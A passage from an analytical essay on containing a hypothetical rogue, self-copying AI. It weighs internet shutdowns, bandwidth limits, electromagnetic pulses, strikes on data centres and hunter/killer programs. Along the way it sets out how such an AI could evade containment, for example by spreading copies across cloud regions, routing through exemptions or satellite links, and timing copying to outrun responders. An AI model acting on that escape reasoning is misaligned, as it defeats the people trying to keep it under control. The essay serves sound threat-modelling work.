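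Their analysis assumes that every network uses BGPsec, an extension of BGP that checks the whole path and not just its starting point. It also doesn't consider that operators might switch the checks off in an emergency. Certificates for starting points have spread quickly, from about 6% of announced address blocks in 2017 to 55% in October 2026, but BGPsec has not. Vermeer cites a small 2022 survey of network operators who had already committed to better routing security, in which only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec. A shutdown through certificates would therefore have limited reach today, but could become more effective if operators adopt BGPsec.

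### Disabling the directory of names

Far fewer organisations run the top level of DNS. Vermeer counts 13 root servers and 12 operators, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Three of the 12, NASA and two bodies within the Department of Defense, are already part of the US government. For these reasons, Vermeer thinks DNS might be a more tractable target than BGP.

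Each root server is a set of machines with identical contents. Vermeer puts the total at nearly 2,000 machines worldwide. The operators would have to switch off all of them from a central point, because resolvers would use any that remained. An operator may also find it hard to enforce a shutdown order on a machine at an internet exchange point abroad if the local host wants to keep it running.

Even a perfect shutdown of the root would take effect slowly, because resolvers would keep using their stored answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, which fits Rothenberger and colleagues' finding that the signed records linking the root to endings such as .org stay valid for 24 hours. At the speed Air and colleagues measured, a rogue AI could complete up to 48 rounds of copying in that time.

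The effect might then fade just as people began to feel it. The entire root zone file is public and only a few megabytes in size. Vermeer notes that network administrators often keep copies, which they could load into their own resolvers. Some would do so within hours to get their customers back online. Unless governments persuaded or forced them to stop, the shutdown would gradually fail.

The more serious objection is that an AI could still reach its copies by their numerical addresses, while a hospital's staff would not know the address of their own records system. The measure would probably weaken the responders more than the AI. It would hinder an AI that relied on ordinary websites or hosted models, but companies have more precise ways to cut off access to those.

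Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 combined routing and naming failures at a single company. A command during routine maintenance disconnected its data centres from each other. Its DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew their own routes. More than 3 billion users lost access to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for about six hours, while the rest of the internet kept working. At its rate of income at the time, the company lost roughly $80–90 million in revenue. The servers were still running, so an AI on one of them could have continued computing. But engineers had lost their usual remote repair tools and had to enter the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them down.

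A global shutdown would create the same problem almost everywhere. Rothenberger and colleagues warn that if routing and naming fail at the same time, they may create circular dependencies, in which engineers need each system to repair the other. Anyone planning a deliberate shutdown would need a way to reverse it without using the internet.

### Disconnecting buildings and cables

Physical disconnection avoids the weakness of the other methods, since an AI can't send data through a disconnected cable. But there would be many connections to cut. Vermeer gives two counts of exchange points, over 1,000 in one database and over 1,500 in another, and counts more than 600 undersea cables, including some that are still planned. He estimates that a full disconnection would need near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Explosives or power cuts would need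 fewer people, but he thinks there are too many sites to destroy without other countries' help.

Vermeer also considers a smaller target, because a few exchange points in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. He thinks disabling the top 10 to 20, along with important groups of cables, could disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

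Vermeer bases part of his case for such chokepoints on a 2016 estimate that 50–70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. If this were true, American authorities could carry out much of a shutdown in one county. Virginia Places' *Virginia and the Internet* reports that the county promoted the 70% figure for decades. Stronge, research chief of TeleGeography, the company whose cable data Vermeer uses, rejects the figure in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* His main evidence, quoted by Cardinal News, is that only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States in 2019.

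Stronge's 23% is a share of capacity, not traffic, and it leaves out traffic that never crosses a border. But most people online live outside the United States, and much of what they send and receive stays in their own country or region, so it is very unlikely that most of the world's traffic passes through one American county. Disconnecting Loudoun, which has an enormous concentration of data centres, would do great damage but would not come close to shutting down the internet.

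#### What happens when cables and buildings fail

On 7 July 2025, a fire in Cairo's Ramses Central building, a hub for Egypt's telecommunications, killed four people. According to APNIC, the fire seriously disrupted internet and phone services, and the stock exchange suspended trading. Vermeer is right that a few buildings can matter a great deal, although losing this one didn't take the whole country offline.

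The effect of a cable cut depends mostly on how many other cables there are. In September 2025, damage to cables in the Red Sea slowed connections in India, Pakistan and the Gulf, but most traffic reached its destination by longer routes. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. Its people had little more than weak satellite links until a ship repaired the cable about five weeks later. A rogue AI would find the most chips in data centres in places like Virginia and Frankfurt, which have many connections.

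Recovery would depend greatly on how the cables were disconnected. Technicians can switch off the equipment where a cable comes ashore and switch it on again later, but repairing a cut cable requires a ship. The world's repair ships fix roughly 200 faults in a normal year, so 600 cut cables would take them about three years at that rate.

Vermeer points out that even if every exchange point and undersea cable were out of use, satellites, connections within countries and private cables would remain. Large technology companies have built their own networks on land and under the sea, which bypass the public exchange points. Several of them also own a large share of the world's AI chips. A shutdown that took homes and hospitals offline could leave a rogue AI in those companies' data centres well connected, unless the companies disconnected their private networks too. Their cooperation may therefore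 achieve more than closing many public exchange points.

Vermeer says prompt physical disconnection would require significantly changing the internet's structure. Governments could, for example, route traffic through fewer buildings and install switches there. Information Age's *Isn’t it time the internet “kill switch” myth died a death?* objects that this would create single points of failure and that the wrong people might gain access to them. Rothenberger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own analysis and want new security systems to be decentralised. Following their advice would make the internet safer against hostile governments but also make a rogue AI harder to cut off. Since attacks and accidents are much more common than rogue AIs that threaten the world, the case for an internet that is easy to shut down is weak.

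### Why national shutdowns are a poor guide

Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries many times. The campaign group Access Now recorded 15 shutdowns in 2015 and 56 in 2016 (CircleID, 2017), and 296 in 2024. Most affected a region or particular services, but some covered nearly a whole country.

| Shutdown | Duration | What stayed connected | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
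| Xinjiang, China, 2009–10 | About 10 months | Some local websites | Traders travelled to other provinces to send email |
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 5 days | One provider that served the stock exchange, for most of that time | At least $90 million, by an OECD estimate |
| Afghanistan, September–October 2025 | About 2 days | Radio and a few satellite links | Disruption to flights, banks and aid work |
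| Iran, from January 2026 | Several weeks | Smuggled satellite terminals and some official users | Loss of online trade and of contact with relatives |

Egypt's government cut off 88% of the country's connectivity within hours. It could do this because a small number of providers followed its orders and the state owned the few cables that led abroad. The United States would be much harder to disconnect. The Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'* quotes Dyn Research, a company that monitored internet traffic, as saying that a country with over 40 providers is "likely to be extremely resistant" to disconnection. A global shutdown would require control over providers in nearly 200 countries.

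All the shutdowns that Rothenberger and colleagues reviewed were local, and governments imposed them on their own countries. A government that orders such a shutdown has legal authority over the companies involved and faces no objections from foreign network operators. A president who tried to shut down the internet in another country, such as China or Brazil, would have neither advantage.

A government trying to stop a protest can tolerate a few thousand people with satellite terminals, because most of the crowd will still lose touch, but a rogue AI could use those terminals to keep its copies in contact. Governments also keep some connections open on purpose, as Egypt did for its stock exchange. In a global shutdown, any exemption for banks or the armed forces could give the AI a way through.

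National shutdowns are also a poor guide to the cost of a global one, because the rest of the world stays online. After Egypt's five-day shutdown, companies there could reconnect to foreign suppliers, banks and software that were working normally. After a global shutdown, everyone would be trying to restart at the same time.

### Would a partial shutdown be enough?

Responding to Vermeer's pessimism, Gruetzemacher argues that people could disrupt a rogue AI without a complete shutdown, although he expects the AI would probably keep spreading around the world. His argument is strongest when applied to the AI copying itself, because it needs a fast connection to send its weights. The transfer times below are based on the sizes of two kinds of model, with nothing else using the connection.

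| Connection speed (megabits per second) | Time to send a 119-gigabyte model | Time to send a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 | 26 hours | 9 days |
| 1 | 11 days | 3 months |

Closing the largest exchange points and cables would force the remaining traffic onto slower routes and congest them. A drop from 1,000 megabits per second to 10 would increase the time needed to copy the AI from 16 minutes to more than a day. Copies could coordinate using far less bandwidth. A thousand words of text take up about 6 kilobytes, which even the slowest connection in the table can send in a twentieth of a second. A partial shutdown would therefore slow the AI's spread much more than it would limit coordination among existing copies.

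Slower copying can turn growth into decline if responders keep removing copies. In the earlier example for Crawley and Tanaka's equation, a rogue population loses 10% of its members in each period. Suppose a period lasts one hour and congestion stretches it to five. If responders still remove copies at the same hourly rate, the loss rises to 50% in each period, and the population can't grow even if every copying attempt succeeds.

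But the responders need the internet to find those copies. If the congestion cut their removal rate to a fifth, the population would again lose only 10% in each period. It could then keep growing, though more slowly than before, so the responders would gain time but lose their chance to reverse the growth. Whether a partial shutdown helps therefore depends heavily on which it slows more, the AI or the responders. An AI that can download published weights from a nearby machine would also lose less than the table indicates.

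Rothenberger and colleagues propose measures that help compare partial and complete shutdowns. Effectiveness is the share of the intended target that a shutdown disconnects, and precision is the share of the total disruption that falls on the target. Palisade's worst-case simulation had 13,000 copies of the AI. If responders isolated that many copies by disconnecting all of the roughly 6 billion people who use the internet, only about one disconnected device in 460,000 would hold a copy, even if each person had just one device. Isolating a few cloud regions could be thousands of times more precise, but it would be less effective if some copies were elsewhere.

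Responders could be more precise by focusing on machines that can run large models. For example, cloud companies could limit outgoing traffic from servers with AI chips to a few megabits per second and leave ordinary connections alone. Most payments and messages would still get through, and copying a large model would take days. Nobody has tested such a limit in an emergency. It would interrupt legitimate AI services that handle images or large files, and it wouldn't affect copies on machines outside the cloud. Still, companies could reverse it in minutes, and it would do far less harm than closing the exchange points that hospitals use.

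A complete shutdown would still have one clear advantage over slower connections, because it would cut some agents off from the models they depend on. An agent's harness, which Nguyen told USA Today may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can run on a different machine from the model and can't do much without it. But an agent with both parts on the same machine would keep running, so even a shutdown of the whole internet would not guarantee success, although Nguyen suggests it would.

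### What people would lose

Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the systems that depend on the internet. An outage in Canada gives some idea of how quickly these can fail. On 8 July 2022, an error during an upgrade brought down the network of Rogers, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service. Debit card payments failed across the country, some people couldn't reach emergency services by phone, and hospitals had trouble contacting their staff. Rogers later gave its customers about C$150 million in credits.

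Many of Rogers' engineers relied on the company's network for their phones and remote tools, so they struggled to contact each other and find the fault. Some had to get SIM cards from competitors. In a global shutdown, competitors' networks would be down too. The people hunting for a rogue AI would have to share evidence, warn the owners of infected machines and distribute repairs by radio, courier or private links prepared in advance. Vermeer's advice to coordinate and plan before a crisis is particularly important here, because responders couldn't use email to set up those links after the shutdown.

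The harm would grow with time. A hospital can use paper records for a day, and a shop can accept cash until it runs out of change. Gruetzemacher warns that digital outages lasting days could cause supply shocks or a complete breakdown of supply chains, because companies use digital systems to order, transport and pay for goods. He says history offers no comparable case, since earlier economies were less vulnerable to such failures. A breakdown in food or medicine deliveries could kill people far from any machine the AI had used.

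There is no reliable estimate of the cost of a global shutdown. World economic output is a little over $300 billion a day, so a shutdown that stopped a tenth of it would cost about $30 billion a day, or more than $400 billion in two weeks. These figures leave out deaths and the cost of restarting. The share could easily be higher than a tenth once warehouses ran empty. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and public institutions for such a disruption, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown when they must if they know that people can survive it.

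Despite the harm it would cause, a shutdown would at best contain the AI. It wouldn't remove any copies or undo what the AI had already started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other people and systems may already have acted on an AI's outputs by the time someone switches it off.

The pressure to reconnect would increase every day. Gruetzemacher thinks a contained rogue AI would probably not reveal itself while the networks were down, which would make restoring them very tempting. A government would see rising costs and no sign of the threat, whether or not its teams had deleted the last copy.

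## Could an electromagnetic pulse or a military strike disable it?

Shutting down the internet would leave every copy of a rogue AI intact on its disk, and the copies could resume when people reconnect. Military force could destroy the disks and chips. The most far-reaching proposal is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that spreads over a wide area from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Armed forces could also bomb data centres and power stations, or use microwave weapons against electronics at short range.

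Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, though he takes it seriously because few other measures would let a single country affect the whole world so quickly. His first reason for doubt is that physics limits how much ground a strong pulse can cover.

### How the pulse forms

Gamma rays cause the most intense part of the pulse, although they make up only about 0.1% of the energy of a typical high-altitude nuclear explosion (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010, *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*). They travel down until they reach denser air, roughly 20 to 40 km above the ground, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction, creating an enormous electric current. Like the current in a radio antenna, it sends out an electromagnetic wave, which reaches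 every place within sight of the explosion. The blast and nuclear radiation do not reach people on the ground.

Engineers divide the pulse into three components, called E1, E2 and E3. The figures below come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* and from Savage's report.

| Component | Duration | Strength | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | About a millionth of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, especially on long cables |
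| E2 | Up to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | Little, since it resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 | A second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Power grids |

E3 occurs because the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and this slow change drives currents through very long conductors. At 35 volts per kilometre, the voltage along a 100 km power line is 3,500 volts, while a 1 cm wire inside a server picks up less than a thousandth of a volt. Grid transformers are built for alternating current, and the nearly steady current from E3 overheats them and makes them draw extra power. If enough transformers draw extra power at once, the grid's voltage can collapse.

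### How strong the pulse would be inside a building

The voltage that E1 produces across a short conductor is roughly the field strength multiplied by the conductor's length. A field of 50,000 volts per metre therefore puts 500 volts across 1 cm. Walls reduce the field, and engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB):

field inside = field outside ÷ 10^(dB/20)

Vermeer cites an estimate that a windowless building with metal siding provides 20 dB of shielding. This divides the field by ten, leaving 50 volts across the same conductor. Concrete and masonry give less protection.

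The peak field occurs only in a small area. Savage and colleagues calculated an example in which the average field across the exposed region is about a tenth of the peak, which gives the following voltages.

| Conductor | Peak field, no shielding | Peak field, metal building | Average field, no shielding | Average field, metal building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 500 V | 50 V | 50 V | 5 V |
| 10 cm | 5,000 V | 500 V | 500 V | 50 V |

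Modern circuits typically run on a few volts, so most of these voltages would be worrying if they reached a chip in full. They often wouldn't, because the voltage depends on which way the conductor points and many devices have some protection against static electricity. But a power or data cable entering the building can carry a surge past the walls, and doors, vents and badly joined panels let some of the field through, so the 20 dB figure is not a safe estimate for every metal building.

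### Why one explosion can't do everything

A higher explosion is visible from more of the Earth's surface. If R is the Earth's radius and h the height of the explosion, the exposed area is

A = 2πR² × h/(R + h)

The pulse from a nuclear explosion at an altitude of 100 km can reach about 3.9 million square km of ground. At 200 km, it can reach about 7.8 million, nearly the area of the contiguous United States. But the gamma rays from a higher explosion spread out more before they reach the air, so the pulse they create is weaker. A larger bomb doesn't solve this, because the peak field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre and depends only loosely on the bomb's total energy.

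Vermeer estimates that even an explosion below 100 km, where the fields are strongest, would produce more than three-quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square km. That is roughly the area of South Korea. The rest of the calculation is simple division:

- The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square km, so it would need about 80 explosions. Vermeer's own range is 50 to 100.
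- A tenth of the world's 150 million square km of land is 15 million, which would need about 150 explosions.
- All of the world's land would need about 1,500.

These numbers are too low if strong fields must cover an area without gaps, because the affected areas would have to overlap, and too high if weaker fields would do enough damage. Data centres also cluster, so a tenth of the land could contain most of the world's AI chips, but many ordinary computers would be outside it.

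### What the tests have found

Direct evidence about the fast pulse comes mainly from nuclear tests in 1962. In July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead, Starfish Prime, about 400 km above the Pacific. Power Magazine reports that it knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 1,450 km away. Most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan are more relevant because they took place over land. Savage and colleagues list damage there to communication lines, power-line insulators, radar systems and diesel generators.

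Neither country's tests predict what would happen today. Hawaii's electronics at the time used vacuum tubes, and its grid used bulky mechanical relays that could withstand surges. Savage and colleagues think the fast pulse would probably cause more trouble now, because modern components are smaller and run on lower voltages. But they reject the popular idea that every device would fail, and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop.

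#### The Electric Power Research Institute's study

The most thorough recent work comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit whose members are mainly power companies. It began a three-year study with 63 utilities in April 2016. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes how engineers sent surges directly into protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. They also exposed relays to strong fields in a laboratory and measured how well substation buildings shielded the equipment inside. They combined these results with computer models of the grid, including a model of E3 from explosions over 11 places in the United States.

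The relays withstood direct exposure to the field better than the engineers expected. But the models predicted higher cable voltages than expected, and the relays failed at lower voltages. Buildings with metal on all six sides gave the relays the best protection, and it was adequate.

EPRI (2019) concluded that the combined effects of E1 and E3 could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one, and would damage few large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had installed protection against E1. But a country that attacked a rogue AI next week would have only the protection already on its grid.

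#### The EMP Commission's view

The EMP Commission, which Congress created in 2001, reached more alarming conclusions. Its chairman, William Graham, warned in 2017 that even a weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons could threaten unprotected systems. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) supports the Commission's conclusions. The task force has more than 360 members from the armed forces, government, national laboratories, universities and industry. Its review gives several reasons for the disagreement.

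| Question | EPRI | EMP Commission or task force |
|---|---|---|
| At what voltage do relays start to fail? | 15,000 volts | 3,000–5,000 volts |
| How strong is E3 at its worst? | 35 volts per kilometre | 85 volts per kilometre |
| How many weapons explode? | One | Possibly several |
| Which parts of the grid matter? | Studied transmission only | Generation and local distribution too |

The difference over relays greatly affects the result. EPRI estimated that about 5% of line terminals in one of America's large connected grids could have a damaged or disrupted relay if the peak field was 25,000 volts per metre, and about 15% if it was 50,000. If relays fail at a third of the voltage EPRI found, the share could be far higher. EPRI did not say which makes of relay it tested, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the equipment or the method explains the different findings.

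The task force also objects that EPRI assumed an explosion too high to produce the strongest E1 field. This objection is weaker than the others because EPRI also considered the 50,000-volt standard. The objection about scope is stronger, and EPRI largely accepts it. Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything", and that nobody should conclude EPRI had solved the problem.

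EPRI and the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force also disagree about how failures would spread. EPRI's model predicted that an attack on the eastern grid would disconnect about 28,000 megawatts of demand, some 40% of what was lost in the blackout of August 2003. Overgrown trees touching power lines set off that blackout, which affected about 50 million people. The Task Force finds it hard to believe that thousands of simultaneous relay failures would cause a smaller one. This doubt is reasonable, and EPRI itself called its finding on immediate blackouts inconclusive because nobody knows how damaged relays would behave. A regional blackout seems likely on either account, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it would become national.

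Both sides have interests in the outcome. Utilities funded EPRI's study and would have to pay for protection. Many specialists on the other side have worked for the contractors that protect military systems. Savage and Radasky also helped run the EMP Commission's relay tests, so Vermeer's main technical source is not independent of the Commission.

#### What this means for data centres

None of these tests covered a working data centre. If EPRI is right, the chips would probably survive fairly well. A large data centre is often a mostly windowless building with metal cabinets inside and equipment to absorb surges on its power supply. It exchanges data with the outside mainly through optical fibre, which is glass and doesn't pick up a voltage. The pulse would cut off its grid power for hours or days, and batteries and generators would take over.

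If the EMP Commission is right, the grid might stay down long enough for the generators to run out of fuel, and the generators' electronics could fail too. The damage to Soviet diesel generators makes this possibility worth taking seriously. The AI's data centres would then stop, but mostly because of a long blackout that would also stop hospitals, water pumps and fuel deliveries.

Utilities deciding how much protection to buy have good reason to prepare for the Commission's estimate. A cautious planner considering a pulse as a weapon would instead assume that the AI will suffer only the damage EPRI expects while people suffer the damage the Commission fears, and few plans could be justified on those assumptions.

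### Four assumptions behind a pulse attack

Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would be viable only if it did enough damage, enough suitable weapons were available, it harmed the AI more than it harmed people, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate.

#### Enough damage

To disable the AI, an electromagnetic pulse would have to do more than interrupt its computers. Savage and colleagues distinguish permanent damage from upset, a temporary disruption that may end by itself or require a restart. A pulse that caused mostly upset might stop the AI's copies for minutes or hours, but they could resume on their own on machines that restart automatically.

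An electromagnetic pulse is more likely to permanently damage equipment that has long cables attached or is switched on. Long cables pick up more of the field, and when equipment is on, its own power supply can feed a short circuit started by the pulse. A laptop running on its battery has only short wires, and a spare disk in a metal cupboard picks up even less of the field, so backups of the AI would be among the things most likely to survive.

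Engineers could reduce some of this uncertainty with better tests, such as exposing a full row of servers to simulated pulses, as EPRI did with relays. But Vermeer sees no practical way to determine the overall effect, because buildings, cables and devices vary so much. A government could confirm that the attack would work only by carrying it out.

#### Enough weapons

The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, far more than the 150 in the example, so the number of warheads alone wouldn't rule out the attack. It is less clear how many of those warheads and their missiles would suit explosions in space. Vermeer is willing to assume that enough would be available for a small set of targets, such as one country's data centres, but expects that a worldwide effect would take hundreds of explosions.

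Timing is also a difficulty, because each explosion ionises the upper air. The air then conducts electricity and must recover before another explosion can produce a full pulse. Vermeer doesn't know how long this takes. If the gap were ten minutes and the explosions had to take place one at a time, 150 of them would take about 25 hours. At the speed that Air and colleagues measured, a rogue AI, warned by the first explosion, could complete 25 to 50 rounds of copying in that time. Explosions on opposite sides of the world might not interfere with each other, so the real delay could be much shorter.

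#### More harm to the AI than to people

The pulse does badly on the comparative-harm test because it is most effective against the long wires of power grids, telephone networks, and water and gas control systems. People need these systems to stay alive and to keep fighting. Large computing sites have thick walls, surge protection and their own generators, which a village clinic usually lacks.

A high-altitude nuclear explosion would also damage satellites. Radiation from the Starfish Prime test disabled several within months, and the world now depends on thousands. People would lose some of the satellite links they could use to coordinate after the grid and the internet failed.

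A pulse could pass the test against some kinds of AI. If the system needed a few enormous data centres, could not repair anything without human workers, and had no copies elsewhere, a long blackout might disable it permanently while people got through the hardship. But responders who knew that much would also know which buildings to disconnect. Vermeer likewise argues that, for specific targets, cutting the power would do less harm than a pulse.

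#### No nuclear retaliation

The United States would launch nuclear weapons to cripple infrastructure in other countries. According to Vermeer, without communication with other governments and credible signals of intent, this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expects it to invite retaliation, possibly even from partners. Russia and China watch for missile launches, and their leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an American warning about a rogue AI was true. A pulse would also be a plausible opening move in a real nuclear war, since it could damage an opponent's communications before other missiles arrived.

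Advance warning could reduce the danger. The president could call other leaders, share the evidence and announce where each missile would explode. But a government planning a surprise attack could make the same claims. If the AI had access to communication networks, it could also forge messages or cast doubt on genuine ones.

The best protection would be an agreement among all the nuclear powers before anyone launched a missile. But needing an agreement would remove most of the reason for using a pulse, which is that one country can act alone. Governments that trusted each other enough to allow nuclear explosions above their own cities could instead order their own data centres to shut down, which would do much less harm.

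All four assumptions have to hold. If each had a 50% chance, which is generous, and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 6%. They are probably not independent, because a pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's hardware would also do more harm to people and give other states more reason to retaliate.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon also disrupts electronics by creating voltages in their wiring, but it uses a generator and an antenna instead of a nuclear bomb. Other states would be less likely to mistake its use for a nuclear attack, and it could leave the surrounding city's power on. Its higher frequencies can pass through smaller gaps in a metal wall than lower frequencies can.

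Its main limitation is distance. As the beam spreads, the field weakens in inverse proportion to distance. A weapon that produced 10,000 volts per metre at 10 metres would produce 1,000 at 100 metres and only 100 at a kilometre. A wall with 20 dB of shielding would reduce that 100 to 10. The weapon therefore has to come close to each building, which is why Vermeer set it aside as hard to extend worldwide.

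Anyone who can safely bring such a weapon up to a data centre can often reach the power switches too, and switching off the servers has a more predictable effect. Microwave weapons, which armed forces have developed largely to stop drones, might be more useful against machines that nobody can approach, such as drones or robots under a rogue AI's control. These weapons could hinder the AI's actions in one place, but destroying its robots would not remove copies of its weights elsewhere.

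### Strikes on data centres

Missiles and drones can destroy a building that its owner refuses to switch off. Four months after Vermeer published his paper, a war provided evidence of what such strikes can do.

In early March 2026, Iran responded to a joint American and Israeli military campaign by attacking Gulf states. Its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*.

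The strikes tested the defences that a rogue AI would have if it ran on a commercial cloud. AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions around the world. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites within 100 km of each other. If one zone fails, the others can take over. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single data centre would be relatively unimportant to Amazon's operations.

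Iran's attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, which defeated the usual backup arrangements (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem had outages. Chan, reporting in the first days, called the disruption localised and limited, while Christian, writing six weeks later, described regional and global disruption. The outages they name are nearly all in the Gulf.

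The damage lasted much longer than a power cut. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). If a rogue AI's only weights had been on those disks, the strikes would have destroyed them permanently, which a shutdown can't do.

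#### Why the copies survived

Most customers kept their data, however. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers to move to other regions after the first Bahrain zone failed in March, and that most had done so before the second failed in April. They had weeks to move, but a rogue AI might need only an hour. It could also ignore the laws that, Christian notes, kept some banks and government agencies from moving their data abroad. To catch the AI, an attacker would have to hit every site that held a copy at almost the same time, or cut the sites' connections first.

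Destroying a large share of the sites would not be enough if the attacker didn't know which ones held the AI. Suppose a rogue AI keeps one copy in each of five AWS regions, chosen at random from the 39. An attacker who destroyed 20 entire regions would have less than a 3% chance of destroying all five copies. The attack would also ruin about half of the world's largest cloud computing business and harm people far beyond the Gulf. This calculation leaves out other cloud companies and private computers, where the AI could keep more copies.

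Knowing the locations would change these odds greatly, since five buildings are a manageable number of targets for a large air force. Chapple calls data centres massive and hard to hide, and Chan notes that their guards and fences are designed to keep out intruders, not missiles. Future sites may be harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centres, which would be better protected from hostile states but also from anyone trying to stop a rogue AI.

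#### When a strike might make sense

A government has little reason to fire a missile at a data centre in its own country. Police can enter the building, and engineers can switch off the servers without killing the staff or destroying evidence about where other copies of the AI have gone. Local authorities can do the same in a friendly country.

That leaves data centres in countries whose governments refuse to act, or whose territory nobody effectively controls. A strike might succeed there if the AI had few copies, responders knew where all of them were, and no one could get inside in time. Even then, it would be an attack on another country's territory. A conventional missile is less likely than a pulse to start a nuclear war by mistake, but the risk is still serious if the country has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead,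 and a government that sees one approaching can't tell which it is carrying.

A strike could also fail without responders realizing it, by destroying the copies they knew about and missing one they didn't. The strike would also have destroyed the logs and disks that might have led investigators to the surviving copy.

### Strikes on power stations

Bombing power stations would usually be worse than bombing the data centre. Batteries and generators would keep the servers running while homes and hospitals lost power. Large power stations and their transformers can take months or years to repair, so people would still be without electricity long after the AI had moved elsewhere or its generators had run out of fuel. An attack on a nuclear power station could also release radiation.

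The case for attacking the power supply is somewhat stronger when a data centre has its own gas turbines and no grid connection, because the damage would fall mainly on that site. But the turbines normally stand next to the servers, so an attacker able to hit them could also hit the servers, which hold the weights.

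## Could another AI be sent to remove it?

A missile can remove a rogue AI from a data centre only by destroying the machines and everything else on them. A program that deleted the AI and left the machines working would do far less harm. Vermeer's third option depends on such programs being possible. He calls them tool AI, meaning AI systems with a narrow job and little or no autonomy.

Vermeer proposes digital vermin and hunter/killer AI. Digital vermin would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs, which might hinder it. Hunter/killer AI would search networks for the rogue AI and delete the copies it found, which could remove it altogether. Both are still only proposals, and Vermeer thinks it is too early to work out most of the technical requirements for digital vermin.

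### What each tool would need

The idea of digital vermin comes from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and jumped from a simulation into real computers. Geist imagined this happening by accident, and Vermeer asks whether people could do it on purpose. He compares it to introducing a pest into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. Criminals already do something similar on a small scale when they secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Digital vermin would take processing time too, but waste it on useless calculations.

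Vermeer lists three properties for each tool. He treats the vermin's kill switch as optional, because people might care more about stopping the rogue AI than about cleaning up afterwards.

| Tool | Property | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | Can break into new systems and keep running there | Plausible |
| Digital vermin | Can change itself enough to colonise new machines and compete with the AI | Unknown |
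| Digital vermin | Has a kill switch | Possible, but conflicts with self-modification |
| Hunter/killer AI | Can break into new systems and keep running there | Plausible |
| Hunter/killer AI | Can disrupt, contain or delete an opponent that adapts | Unknown |
| Hunter/killer AI | Stays under human control or shares human aims | Unknown, and may conflict with the ability to win |

Vermeer considers it reasonable to assume the necessary skill at breaking into machines, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. However, the responders might not have an equally skilled AI. The rogue AI's developer probably would, since it would still have the original weights, but using them would mean sending a near-identical system after the escaped one. Vermeer also notes that the plan fails if the rogue AI has made its machines immune to the vermin, for instance by repairing the flaw it used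 to get in.

Vermeer doesn't discuss the conflict over the kill switch, which arises because programs that change as they spread undergo natural selection. A change that broke the switch wouldn't harm a copy, and would let it survive when people used the switch. If ten million copies were running and one in a million had a broken switch, ten would survive the shutdown and could spread again.

Digital vermin would also harm the people whose machines they entered. Suppose a hospital's server divides its processing time equally among its programs, and a rogue AI and the patient record system each get half. The vermin would have to add 18 programs to cut the AI's share to a tenth of what it was, and this would cut the record system's share by the same amount.

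A hunter/killer AI could be much more precise. On many machines it wouldn't have to break in, because cloud companies and other owners who wanted help could install it themselves, as they install antivirus software. It would need hacking skills only where owners refused, didn't respond or had lost control of their machines to the rogue AI.

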